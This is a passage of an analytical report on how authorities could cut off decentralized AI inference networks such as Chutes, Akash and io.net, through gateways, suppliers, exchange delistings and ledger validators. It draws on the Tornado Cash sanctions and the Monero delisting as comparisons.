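Without a gateway, a node's owner can still clear the machine and run the same public model with ordinary software. Even Chutes' development kit has a test mode that, according to Chutes, runs an application on the developer's own computer and answers requests there. But the owner loses the supply of customers, because few people would look for one stranger's server, pay its owner separately and trust that it was running the right model.

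Someone would have to rebuild the gateway to reconnect the nodes, and much of its code is public. Chutes publishes the software for the validator and API, for managing miners' machines, and for the protected environment on each node. It keeps the code for several security checks private, including those that inspect a node's files, confirm which model produced each text token, and test the GPU. A successor would have to obtain these checks, write replacements, or accept that some miners would cheat.

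The signing keys are not public. Nodes accept calls from a validator they are configured to trust, and protected nodes run only applications signed by Chutes. A successor without the keys would have to persuade each miner to change its settings.

The customer records would be just as hard to replace. Chutes keeps accounts, access keys, usage limits and balances in its own database. Suppose a customer sends Chutes $100 worth of TAO and spends $70 of it. Bittensor's ledger records the $100 deposit but not the spending, so a successor couldn't tell that the customer has $30 left. Card payments go through Stripe and aren't recorded on the ledger.

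If the existing team kept its keys and a recent copy of the database, it could plausibly reopen on new servers within hours or days. Outsiders with only the public code might need weeks or months, mostly to recruit miners and customers. Seizing the servers would therefore stop the service only briefly unless the authority also obtained the keys or the team's cooperation. The authority would know whom to approach, because in TAO Daily's *Bittensor's Biggest Subnet Speaks Out*, Jon Durbin describes a central entity that coordinates several groups of contractors, who handle the infrastructure and daily operations.

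#### Whether other validators could take over

Chutes' software allows for more than one gateway. The miner's settings include a list of validators, each with its own API, store of applications and channel for sending instructions. By default, the list contains only Chutes' validator, and the setup file in Chutes' *Node bootstrapping* assigns every GPU server to it. The validator sends prompts directly to the server. A second organization could relay prompts in the same way if it ran the complete system and miners assigned servers to it.

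Most other validators have a cheaper option that involves no relaying. Rayon Labs' program *Chutes auditor* downloads the central validator's hourly records of every request and uses them to calculate what each miner should earn. In its published example from early 2025, the calculated shares were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual ones. A validator can submit these results to the ledger as its own scores.

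Bittensor's ledger can thus show several validators grading subnet 64 while a single gateway carries the traffic. If that gateway failed, the hourly records would stop too. The validators could still submit scores based on the previous seven days of records, so miners might keep earning for some time after users stopped getting answers.

### Networks with other routes

#### Akash

On Akash, each provider's server receives prompts directly, so there is no central gateway for them. If Console, a hosted service, closed, customers who hold their own keys could still rent machines from the command line, and models already running would keep processing prompts.

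Customers' machines would keep running only until their deposits ran out, however. At Akash's example price of 6 ACT an hour, the minimum deposit of about 5 ACT lasts 50 minutes, while 1,000 ACT lasts almost a week. Closing Console could therefore cut off customers who depend on it to add money, some within an hour and others days later, but it would barely affect those who manage their own accounts.

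To stop every model on Akash at once, an authority would have to reach the providers. It would start with the largest, since a provider with 20% of the rented machines is also the gateway for 20% of the service.

#### io.net

io.net resembles Chutes more than Akash. The company runs what engineers call the control plane, the servers that log customers in, assign machines to them, test the hardware and take payments. It also sells answers from ready-made models through its own API, called IO Intelligence. If the company switched off the control plane, nobody could rent a machine and no owner could add one. Machines that customers had already rented might keep running, depending on how far their connections rely on io.net's servers.

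An outage at io.net gives a rough idea of repair times. On 28 April, probably in 2025, some of the company's ready-made models became unavailable. According to its status notice, *A partial service disruption is being investigated*, most were back after about 23 hours. The DeepSeek R1 model took longer, and io.net closed the incident after about 50 hours. The company was trying to restore service throughout and still had its staff, keys and records. A team that had lost any of these would probably need longer. The notice doesn't give the cause, so the fault may have been in the nodes rather than the control plane.

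#### POKT

POKT Network was designed to have several competing gateways. It began in 2020 as a way for apps to read data from blockchains and has since handled more than 740 billion requests. Its developers have proposed using the same structure for AI. Model developers would supply the models, and independent operators would run them. Gateways would compete for customers, collect requests from apps and distribute them among the operators, but would not manage their nodes.

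If one gateway closed, its customers could open an account with another and reach the same nodes. How easily they could switch depends on how evenly the gateways share the traffic. Suppose three gateways carry 80%, 15% and 5% of requests. Closing the largest would stop 80% of requests at once, and the other two would have to grow to five times their size to replace it. With three equal gateways, closing one would stop a third of requests, and the other two would only need to grow by half.

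#### Petals

In Petals, the user's own program does the gateway's job of finding servers and passing data between them. To join the network, the program first contacts one of a few starting peers, computers that provide newcomers with the addresses of other participants. The starting peers' own addresses come with the Petals software. If all these peers went offline, new users and servers couldn't join unless they learned another participant's address. Those already connected could carry on, because they share the network's directory among themselves. The project's status page only displays which servers are online and which models are complete, so losing it would make problems harder to see but wouldn't interrupt inference.

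### Access to the ledger

Most wallets and miners' programs don't keep a copy of the ledger. They send their transactions to a computer that does, called an RPC endpoint. The software usually has a default endpoint. Bittensor's standard tools, for example, connect to a server run by the Opentensor Foundation unless the user chooses another.

If that server closed, people using the default settings couldn't register a miner, transfer tokens or submit scores until they switched to another. The ledger would keep running, and Chutes would keep answering requests. Validators and miners can also run their own copy of the ledger. Rayon Labs tells validators to do this, or to use a server with a complete archive, if they want to check a full week of Chutes' records.

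Closing the default endpoint would help an authority most just after a raid, when it would delay new miners trying to register. Professional operators would be delayed only briefly, but ordinary token holders, who may not know that their wallet has an endpoint setting, could be stuck for longer.

### Companies that the front ends depend on

A front end relies on many businesses that have no connection to the network. Chutes, for example, names several of its suppliers.

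| Supplier | What it could withdraw | Likely effect on Chutes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar or registry | Chutes' domain name | Customers and miners can no longer find the gateway, though its servers still run |
| Content-delivery firm, if Chutes uses one | Forwarding of web traffic and protection against floods of fake requests | An interruption until Chutes routes traffic another way |
| Stripe | Card payments | Existing balances still work, and customers can pay in TAO |
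| Google and GitHub | Sign-in with their accounts | Customers can log in with a code that Chutes issues |
| Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models | Model files | Nodes that have a copy continue, but others can't download one |
| App stores | Apps for wallets or chat | Very little, since developers' programs call the API directly |

The domain name is the most powerful of these levers. Chutes uses one domain for its API, its application store and the channel that carries instructions to miners. A registrar can suspend a domain in one action, which takes effect over minutes or hours as computers discard saved addresses. But the gateway's operators can register another name for a few dollars. The halt then lasts until they have told customers and miners the new name, which is quick only if they have everyone's email address.

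Cutting off card payments takes effect more slowly. TAO Daily reports that revenue covered about two-thirds of Chutes' operating costs and newly issued tokens covered the rest. If many customers pay by card, losing Stripe wouldn't interrupt service on the first day but would strain Chutes' budget within weeks.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In 2022, the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that makes payments harder to trace. This is the best-measured case of what happens when companies close the routes to a decentralized service, although it did not involve AI.

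Users of Tornado Cash deposit equal amounts of cryptocurrency into a shared pool. Each can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which of them made a given withdrawal. Tornado Cash runs as a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on Ethereum's ledger that every computer keeping the ledger can execute. Its developers made the contracts impossible for anyone, including themselves, to change or delete.

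On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from dealing with it. OFAC alleged that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

#### What closed

Companies reacted within days. The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* reports that the project's website, email and accounts on the code-hosting service GitHub went down. Infura and Alchemy, two large operators of RPC endpoints, blocked access to Tornado Cash. A lawyer for Infura's owner said he understood that Tornado Cash's website had relied on Infura to communicate with Ethereum. The Defiant's *Degens Tweak Feds to Protest Tornado Cash Ban* reports that GitHub also suspended contributors' personal accounts. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, froze about 75,000 USDC at the sanctioned addresses.

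*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that major wallets also disabled their links to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings. In September, OFAC acknowledged in its guidance that the website was gone, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*. People with some technical skill could still call the contracts from a command line.

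#### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the most careful estimate of the decline. On Ethereum, average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. Transactions stayed low until the data ended in December 2023.

Cristodaro and colleagues reported a steeper fall, with use of Tornado Cash dropping by more than 90% within a month on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. But they give an earlier average of over 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum, which can't be right for the whole period before the sanctions. At that rate, Tornado Cash would have received more than 500,000 deposits by then, while their own table counts about 202,000 up to June 2025. They may have measured the fall from an unusually busy period, so 72% is the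 safer figure for the lasting decline.

New people could still use the service. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about $63 million in the eight weeks after the sanctions. Only 75 had deposited before. Some of the other 412 were probably new addresses of earlier users, since people who want privacy change addresses often.

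The studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that users withdrew heavily at first, but deposits then built up again until every pool except the largest held more than before. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools held over 200,000 ETH before the sanctions, lost more than two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their table leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, only about a quarter below 200,000, which fits Brownworth and colleagues' findings better.

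The sanctions on Tornado Cash did little to keep its transactions off the Ethereum ledger. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks less, and the validators who approve the blocks least. Earlier research that they cite found that Tornado Cash transactions took only seconds longer to go through. The routes into the service were therefore a much better place to apply pressure than the machines that ran it.

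#### How the sanctions ended

Six Tornado Cash users sued the U.S. Department of the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and an appeals court ruled in their favor on 26 November 2024. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains that sanctions law let the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, block a foreign person's property, but the court held that unchangeable smart contracts are nobody's property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to a Texas court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the department described the removal as its own choice and that the plaintiffs feared it might impose the sanctions again. Criminal cases against the developers continued. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use had not recovered by June 2025, although the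 contracts had worked the whole time.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

About a quarter of the transactions continued because the government had no gateway to close. Chutes has a gateway, so an order to Chutes could stop every answer within seconds. The court's ruling would also be of little help to Chutes, because its gateway has an owner. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, and Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) describes the appeals court's reply that the contracts, unlike a vending machine, have no owner.

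It is also unclear how much of the 72% fall came from closing websites and endpoints. The sanctions threatened users with penalties too, and there was no similar unsanctioned service to compare. Use fell almost as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to American companies, so fear of the law or shared wallet software probably caused much of the drop. Tornado Cash also hides people less well when fewer use it, which gives the remaining users a reason to leave, whereas an AI model's answers don't get worse when it loses customers.

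The largest difference is that a smart contract needs no GPUs. Ethereum's computers keep Tornado Cash available at almost no extra cost, even if nobody uses it for a month, while an inference node costs money every hour. The example network that supported 150 servers on $50,000 a day in tokens and $25,000 from customers could support only 114 if its customer revenue fell by 72%. Tornado Cash's own token lost about 60% of its value within days of the announcement. If the network's token also fell that far, only 54 servers would cover their costs.

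## Exchange listings and the token price that pays the nodes

Chutes' miners earn tokens but pay for GPUs, hosting and electricity in ordinary money, so a fall in the token price can drive some of them out. This gives crypto exchanges, where people trade tokens for dollars, euros or won, some power over the network. An exchange can decide on its own to list a token (open trading in it) or delist it (end that trading), and a regulator can press the exchanges in its country to delist.

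### From tokens to an electricity bill

People often describe miners' pay as an amount of TAO, such as 1,476 TAO a day for the whole network, but miners never receive that TAO. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that new TAO goes into trading pools, one for each subnet, while miners earn the subnet's own token, known generically as alpha. For a miner on Chutes, the path to the electricity bill has four steps:

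1. About every 12 seconds, the ledger creates up to one Chutes token for the subnet's participants. It normally pays them every 72 minutes. Under the default split, miners get 41%, or about 2,950 tokens a day between them.
2. The miner swaps the tokens for TAO in the subnet's pool, a reserve of both currencies on the ledger. The price depends on how much of each the pool holds.
3. The miner sends the TAO to an exchange and sells it for dollars, or finds a private buyer.
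4. The miner moves the dollars to a bank account and pays the hosting company or electricity supplier.

If an exchange delists TAO, miners can no longer sell it there (step 3). The ledger still pays them, the pool still works, and they can sell on any other exchange that accepts them as customers.

Delisting the Chutes token itself would have even less effect. DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto projects, reported about $554,000 of trading in the token on decentralized venues on one day in late November 2026, and only $5,900 on centralized exchanges. No company lists the token in the ledger's pool, so none can remove it.

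The pool can also absorb what miners sell. It held TAO worth $34.6 million, so at $10.83 per token its other half would be about 3.2 million Chutes tokens. If the pool holds A tokens and someone sells it B more, the new price is roughly (A / (A + B))² times the old one. If every miner sold a full day's pay, the price would fall by about 0.2%. If miners, scoring validators and the subnet owner sold everything they received for 100 days and nobody bought, it would fall by about a third.

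#### Where people trade TAO

TAO's listings matter more, because TAO's dollar price affects the value of every subnet token. In June 2026, AMBCrypto listed ten markets that together handled 52% of TAO trading. KuCoin had 17.7% and Binance 16.4%, and both serve customers worldwide from outside the United States and the European Union. The American exchanges Coinbase and Kraken together had less than 6%, and Bitvavo, a Dutch exchange, had 3%. An order that reached only American exchanges would leave most trading in place. Sanctions would probably reach further, since foreign exchanges also need banks and many want American customers.

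The amount someone can sell before the price drops by 2% is a better guide than trading volume to whether miners could still cash out. CoinGecko, a price tracker, publishes this figure for each market. In late November 2026, with TAO at about $183, it totaled $3.1 million across ten leading markets and was $59,000 in the thinnest. Chutes' miners together earned about $32,000 a day, so one small exchange would be enough for them to cash out.

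Miners could therefore usually still sell their tokens after a delisting, but at a lower price, because investors would lose an easy way to buy TAO and some would sell what they had. A new listing can raise the price. When Upbit, South Korea's largest exchange, opened trading in TAO in February 2026, the price rose significantly, according to CryptoRank's *Upbit Lists Bittensor (TAO) with KRW, BTC, and USDT Trading Pairs*.

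### How much of the pay comes from investors

The research firm Pine Analytics argues in *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) that customers' payments fall far short of the miners' costs. If they covered those costs, the token price would hardly matter. In March 2026 the firm put Chutes' share of new TAO at 14.4%, or about 518 TAO a day. That was worth $52 million a year at $275 per TAO, or $60 million at April's price of about $320. The firm put customer revenue at $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, so each dollar from customers came with $22 to $40 in subsidy.

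This overstates the subsidy to the nodes. The 518 TAO would have gone to Chutes' pool, and miners get 41% of the subnet's rewards. Chutes may not have been receiving that TAO at all. TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* quotes or paraphrases a reply from Seth Bloomberg of Unsupervised Capital, a hedge fund that invests only in Bittensor, who says Chutes was getting no new TAO at the time and still paid its miners. A subnet could get no new TAO because its share then depended on whether investors were moving TAO into or out of it, as TAO Daily explained. Bittensor has since returned to a formula based mainly on subnet token prices, and in its August 2026 model Chutes receives more than any other subnet.

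Pine Analytics' revenue figure was also too low. According to DefiLlama's monthly totals, Chutes took in $1.39 million from January to March 2026, more than the low end of the firm's estimate for a full year. From June to August, revenue was $1.14 million, or about $12,400 a day.

A better estimate starts with the tokens that miners receive. The table assumes that Chutes uses Bittensor's default split. The November rows use a token price of $10.83. They use revenue from June to August because DefiLlama's September figure looks incomplete.

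| What counts as subsidy | Value per day | Value per year | Multiple of customer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Analytics, March 2026: 518 TAO | $142,000 | $52 million | 22 to 40 |
| 41% of that | $58,000 | $21 million | 9 to 16 |
| All Chutes tokens paid out, November 2026 | $78,000 | $28 million | 6.3 |
| Miners' 41% of those tokens | $32,000 | $12 million | 2.6 |

The last row matters most for keeping nodes running. Miners received tokens worth about two and a half times what customers paid. TAO Daily reported earlier that revenue covered two-thirds of Chutes' operating costs, which would imply costs of about $19,000 a day at the summer's revenue. That is less than miners received, but both figures can be right if miners earn more than they spend, or if Chutes holds back some of their tokens.

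The same correction changes Pine Analytics' claim about prices. The firm divided the value of the 518 TAO by 101 billion text tokens a day and concluded that an unsubsidized Chutes would have to charge $1.41 per million. Together AI, a conventional inference company, charged $0.88 for a comparable model. Counting only the miners' 41% lowers the Chutes price to $0.58, which is less than Together AI's. But outsiders can't check the 101 billion figure. Chutes' traffic through OpenRouter fell from about 42 billion text tokens a day in early February 2026 to 6.8 billion by April. If total traffic fell by a similar proportion, the cost of each text token was several times higher.

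#### What would remain without investors

Customers' money reaches miners indirectly. Gaspar reports in *State of Bittensor* that Chutes spends most or all of its revenue buying its own token on the market. This supports the price at which miners sell, so their $32,000 already includes part of the $12,400 a day.

If investors stopped buying altogether, the pool's reserves would limit miners' losses for a while, but eventually sellers together could take out no more than customers put in. If only miners sold, they would get the full $12,400 a day, 61% less than before. If validators and the subnet owner also sold, miners would get 41% of that, or about $5,100 a day, 84% less than before.

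Pine Analytics estimated that running a model with 70 billion parameters on one H100, a data center GPU, costs $40 to $50 a day. At $45 a day, miners' November pay would cover about 710 of these chips. Customer revenue alone would cover 110 to 280, so Chutes would be much smaller but would still answer prompts.

Chutes' owner could also reduce miners' losses from a fall in the token price. Bittensor lets subnet owners change the split, and an owner who gave up the usual 18% could raise the miners' share from 41% to 59%, which would make up for a 30% fall. The company could also avoid the token by paying miners in dollars from its revenue.

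#### When emission will fall

Bittensor will cut emission again without intervention, but not soon. Fortune (2025) reports that the first halving, on 15 December 2025, reduced new TAO from 7,200 to 3,600 a day. The next comes when total issuance reaches 15.75 million TAO. Issuance was 11.22 million on 11 August 2026, and at 3,600 a day the remaining 4.53 million will take about 1,260 days, until January 2030. Fees and registration payments that return to the unissued supply would delay the halving. Pine Analytics expected it in late 2026 or 2027, which is impossible at the current rate.

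Even then, miners' pay in subnet tokens won't change, because a TAO halving only slows the flow of money into the pools, according to Learn Bittensor, the network's documentation site. Miners' token pay halves when their own subnet has issued 10.5 million tokens. Chutes had issued about 6.5 million by late November 2026 and adds at least 7,200 a day, so it should reach that total in the first half of 2028.

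### Networks whose customers pay in dollars

Akash prices its leases in dollar-based credits, so a $6-an-hour lease would still be $6 an hour if AKT lost half its value. A provider who takes payment in AKT still needs somewhere to sell it, so a delisting would add cost and delay. But the provider would still have paying customers, and therefore a reason to keep the machine on.

io.net pays the owners of machines in IO even when customers pay by card, so those owners are exposed to the token's price in much the same way as Chutes' miners. Because io.net runs its own payments, it could switch to dollars or to a stablecoin, a dollar-linked token such as USDC. How much it could afford to pay would then depend on its customers.

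For both networks, the split of token trading by exchange is therefore a weaker guide to the service than it is for Bittensor. A delisting can't affect Petals, since its volunteers never received tokens.

### What delisting did to Monero

Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much, is the best test of this lever. Regulators have pressed exchanges to drop such coins, and several large exchanges have done so. OKX removed Monero at the end of 2023, and Binance announced in February 2024 that it would too.

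Digital Money Box's *Monero Plummets Following Major Crypto Exchange Delisting, Are More Losses Imminent?* reports that Monero fell from $165 to $148 within half an hour of Binance's announcement and to about $112 within a day, a drop of about a third. The price fell this quickly even though Binance's customers could deposit Monero until 21 February and withdraw it until 20 May.

A price fall on the day of an announcement can be panic that soon passes. *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?* (Renwick and Gleasure, 2026) therefore uses a method called synthetic control to estimate what Monero would have been worth without the delisting. The estimate is based on a mixture of other assets whose price had closely followed Monero's before the delisting. Monero did significantly worse than the estimate and did not immediately recover.

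Monero's price later recovered. In early 2026, the exchange MEXC published an article that put it at about $329, twice its price before the announcement. Other causes could explain much of that rise, but the delisting clearly did not keep the price down permanently.

The evidence on Monero use is mixed. *It's Back to Bitcoin for Darknet Markets After Monero's Binance Delisting* cites public ledger data showing that daily Monero transactions had halved in a year, and reports that some illegal online markets were going back to Bitcoin because Monero had become harder to buy. *Monero in 2025*, by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, found that transactions held steady above their pre-2022 level. Both findings can be true if use was unusually high in early 2023. Either way, Monero's ledger kept working and people kept using it.

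If TAO fell by a third, as Monero did, and the Chutes token's price in TAO stayed the same, miners' pay would drop from $32,000 to about $21,500 a day. At $45 per GPU a day, that would cover 480 GPUs instead of 710.

TAO might fall further than Monero did. Many people want Monero for private payments and will go to some trouble to get it, but people mostly hold TAO as an investment and can easily choose another. Some also stake their TAO through an exchange. Gaspar notes that Kraken is the second-largest validator by TAO staked across the whole network. If Kraken dropped the token, its customers would have to move their TAO or sell it.

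### How many nodes leave when pay falls

TAO has often lost this much without any delisting. In April 2026 it fell 24% within hours because of a dispute with one of its leading developers, according to Gaspar, and Chutes' revenue in May was almost the same as in April. TAO fell again, by 38%, in the 30 days to 10 June, according to AMBCrypto's data. This time Chutes' revenue fell 24% from May to June and stayed near the lower level through August.

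The June drop may not be due to the token, because Chutes was also removing unprofitable models and planning to raise its prices. Revenue is also only a proxy for capacity. Continuous public counts of Chutes' GPUs are hard to find, as are counts for Akash and io.net that span a large fall in AKT or IO.

The clearest record of lost capacity comes from early 2026, and the token price doesn't explain it. Chutes had been giving away a lot of computing. *Community Announcement* (Agar, 2026) lists the bills of Chutes' heaviest users, including one customer on the $20 monthly plan who had used $6,488 worth of service in 30 days, or 324 times what they paid. Chutes ended a free allowance of 200 requests a day, capped each subscriber's usage at five times the plan's price, and removed four demanding models from its $3 plan.

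Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, reported the results three weeks later. Chutes had stopped or lost about 40 billion text tokens a day of cheap or free work:

- about 20 billion from a free service that a sponsor had offered through OpenRouter
- about 10 billion from the free allowance, which cost roughly $6 a month for each of 11,000 users
- about 10 billion from a private model that cost nine times what it earned

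Over six weeks, the volume of text tokens fell by 45% and revenue fell by a quarter, while revenue per GPU rose from $4.05 to $5.89. The number of active GPUs must therefore have fallen to about 52% of its earlier level (0.75 ÷ 1.45). By May the number was down by two-thirds since December, but paying customers could still use the service.

TAO rose for much of this time, from about $189 in mid-February to $275 in late March. Chutes shrank anyway, partly by choice and partly because GPUs had become scarce. TAO Daily reports that the tokens miners earned had once been enough to attract servers with H200s, a newer data center GPU, at about $0.77 an hour, and that this market had largely disappeared by May.

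A network can thus lose most of its nodes and keep its paying customers. If an authority pushed down the token price, Chutes would probably drop its free and discounted work first. A dangerous user willing to pay full price might be among the last to lose access.

### Whether operators would work at a loss

Some miners might keep operating after a delisting because they expect the price to recover. Bitcoin miners have a reputation for this, and Monero's recovery shows that this expectation can be correct.

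But a miner who expects the price to recover usually does better by switching off the GPU and buying tokens. Suppose a GPU costs $45 a day to run and earns tokens worth $30, and the miner is sure the price will double. Spending $45 to run the GPU earns tokens that will be worth $60, while spending it on tokens directly buys tokens that will be worth $90. Anyone who has TAO can buy Chutes tokens from the pool on Bittensor's ledger.

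Mining at a loss makes more sense for someone who can't avoid the costs. A miner who has already paid three months' rent on a server saves nothing by turning it off, and one with a deposit locked on the ledger may want to stay and earn it back. A large holder of Chutes tokens, or the company itself, may also run servers at a loss to protect the tokens' value.

The hardware's potential earnings elsewhere also matter. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work (2026)* studied Pearl, a network that pays GPU owners in tokens for doing calculations. After new Pearl mining software appeared, the share of cheaper GPUs in use on the rental market vast.ai rose from 57% to 94%, and their median price rose by 38%. Prices for data center GPUs, which few people used for Pearl, rose by only 15%, so the study attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to mining. This assumes that prices for both kinds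 of GPU would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Pearl shows how readily GPU owners switch to whichever use pays best. When GPUs are scarce, a Chutes miner whose pay falls can probably rent the machine to someone else. A miner who waited for pay to recover would lose that rent while still paying for electricity.

Some Bittensor miners appear to work for nothing. Gaspar found that in April 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners. He asks how those miners get paid, if at all. Some subnet owners may run the machines themselves or pay for them in another way. A subnet funded like this could keep running after a delisting as long as its owner had money.

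### How long a delisting would take to remove capacity

The token price would fall within minutes or hours of an announcement, but nodes would leave much more slowly. Miners who rent GPUs by the hour could stop within days. They would have little reason to delay, because Chutes pays for the previous seven days of work and a miner who stops today can still collect part of that pay.

Many miners can't leave so quickly. TAO Daily reports that longer GPU rental commitments had become standard by May 2026, and miners with these contracts would probably stay until the contracts expired or they could pass the machines to someone else. Miners who own their machines would stay longer still if their pay covered running costs.

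Chutes would probably lose little capacity in the first few days after the announcement, with most of the loss coming between two weeks and three months after it. Chutes' own cuts fit that range, since they removed about half of its GPUs in six weeks. This estimate assumes that several large exchanges delist TAO at about the same time. If only one did, traders could move to the others, and the price might recover before many contracts ran out.

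Even if every centralized exchange delisted a token, its holders would still have some ways to sell it. Bevah (2026), in *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*, attributes part of a September rally in TAO to new access through Raydium, a decentralized exchange on Solana. A miner can trade TAO for a stablecoin in such a market and then sell the stablecoin on a centralized exchange. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze miners' accounts, as Circle did with Tornado Cash's, but it would first have to identify them.

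## Chain validators and the power to stop the ledger

Chain validators, the machines that add blocks to a ledger, can cut off miners' pay within minutes, whereas a delisting only lowers its value. The organization that runs Bittensor's chain validators has already blocked all transactions once. But nodes don't need the ledger to answer prompts, so a network's service can continue long after whoever controls the ledger stops its payments.

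### How the three ledgers agree on a block

A ledger needs rules for who writes the next block of transactions and when that block becomes final, meaning nobody can reverse it. Bittensor handles the two separately. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, the network uses proof of authority, in which only approved validators, called authorities, can write blocks or vote on them.

Aura, the method for writing blocks, divides time into 12-second slots and gives each slot to one authority. That authority gathers the waiting transactions and publishes a block. If that authority is offline, the slot passes without a block and the next authority takes its turn.

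A different method, GRANDPA, makes blocks final. According to the documentation of Substrate, the software kit used to build Bittensor's ledger, each authority votes for the block it considers best, and the vote also counts for every earlier block in the same chain. A block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the voting weight supports it.

Suppose there are 20 authorities with equal votes. Finalizing a block takes two-thirds of the votes, so 14 authorities must agree. If seven go offline, the other 13 can't finalize anything. They can still write blocks in their own slots, so the ledger gets 13 blocks every four minutes instead of 20. Users see their transactions appear, but an exchange that waits for finality won't credit a deposit. As soon as one of the seven returns, the 14 can finalize the backlog. Block production stops only if all 20 go offline.

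These shares matter only if the authorities are independent of one another. In January 2026 the Opentensor Foundation ran all of Bittensor's chain validation, so it could have stopped the ledger with a single decision.

Akash's ledger belongs to the Cosmos family, in which validators vote on each block. Midnight, a blockchain project that uses Aura and GRANDPA, contrasts them with this method. If validators with a third of the voting power are absent, the rest can't approve the next block and the ledger stops.

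Akash has about 100 validators, according to Daodu (2026) in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*. If they all had equal stake, 34 would have to drop out to stop the ledger. But voting power depends on stake, and the largest validators usually have far more than the rest. Sultanik, Remie and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* that as few as 6 of the 125 validators on Cosmos together held a third of the stake in August 2021. The number for Akash may differ, but it is probably well below 34.

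On Solana, which io.net uses for payments, the same count was 19 of 876. Solana has since begun replacing its voting system with Alpenglow. Faridi (2026), in *Solana’s Alpenglow Upgrade Activates October 21, Targeting 150ms Finality*, reports that the upgrade should cut the time to finality from 12.8 seconds to about 0.15. According to AiSeek's *Alpenglow cuts Solana finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds* (2026), validators with 80% of the stake can finalize a block in one round of voting. It also notes that reports give different activation dates. A slower path adds a second round of voting and needs only 60%. Stopping finality under Alpenglow would therefore require more than 40% of the stake to be absent, compared with a third before.

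The day before the planned switch, 151 validators with 20.3% of the stake were not ready, according to EconoTimes' *Oct. 20 Snapshot Flags 151 Solana Validators Ahead of Alpenglow* (2026). If none of them had caught up, the others would have fallen just short of the 80% needed for the fast path but could still have used the slow one.

| | Bittensor | Akash | Solana (io.net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can validate | An approved set | About 100 validators with enough stake | Anyone with the hardware; votes depend on stake |
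| Absent voting weight that stops finality | One-third | One-third | One-third before Alpenglow, over 40% with it |
| What happens to new blocks | They continue, more slowly | They stop | The ledger stalls |
| How many parties would have to act | One (January 2026) | Unknown; 6 on Cosmos in 2021 | 19 in 2021, under the old system |

Akash is giving up its own ledger. Its token holders voted 97.3% in favor of moving the token to Solana in early November 2026, Daodu reports. Moving the marketplace requires another vote, and the plan calls for at least six weeks of testing by providers and a 14-day rehearsal, so the marketplace is unlikely to move before 2027. Akash expects to pay Solana fees of 0.075 SOL (about $7) a day for the whole marketplace instead of paying 100 validators.

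After that move, an authority could stop Akash's ledger only by stopping Solana, which would also halt the payments of every unrelated project that uses it. Few emergencies would justify that. Bittensor's ledger serves only Bittensor, but stopping it would still affect more than a hundred subnets unrelated to Chutes.

### The Bittensor stop of July 2024

On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets, using keys stolen through a malicious software package. The times, in UTC, appear in both the foundation's post-mortem, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), and *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor.

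- **19:06** The thefts begin.
- **19:20** The thief starts sending TAO over a bridge, a service that exchanges it for an equivalent token on Ethereum.
- **19:26** The foundation notices unusual transfers.
- **19:31** Manifold and the bridge's own team close the bridge.
- **19:41** The foundation puts the chain validators behind a firewall and the ledger into "safe mode".

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. According to Manifold, 3,000 TAO got across the bridge, and the thief then sent another 10,000 without realizing the bridge had closed. The bridge's operators trapped almost a third of the stolen money by closing just the bridge, ten minutes before the foundation stopped every transaction on the network. Manifold attributes its speed mostly to luck, since other people had warned it about the theft.

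The foundation controlled the chain validators and acted without a vote, 15 minutes after it noticed the theft. CryptoSlate quotes Bittensor co-founder Ala Shaabana describing the ledger as still producing blocks but accepting no transactions.

Public trackers appeared to contradict him. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024) cited a tracker whose latest block was about three hours old, and CryptoSlate later found a gap of about ten hours. The most likely explanation is that the firewall kept new blocks from reaching any tracker outside it.

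The block numbers support Shaabana. Manifold's timeline puts block 3,307,851 at about 19:15 on 2 July 2024. Shin reports in *The Bittensor Halt* that the ledger froze at block 5,611,658 on 20 May, and the block number implies that the year was 2025. At 12 seconds each, the 2,303,807 blocks between those two points would take 320 days to produce, and 321 to 322 days passed. The ledger therefore missed only one or two days' worth of blocks in more than ten months.

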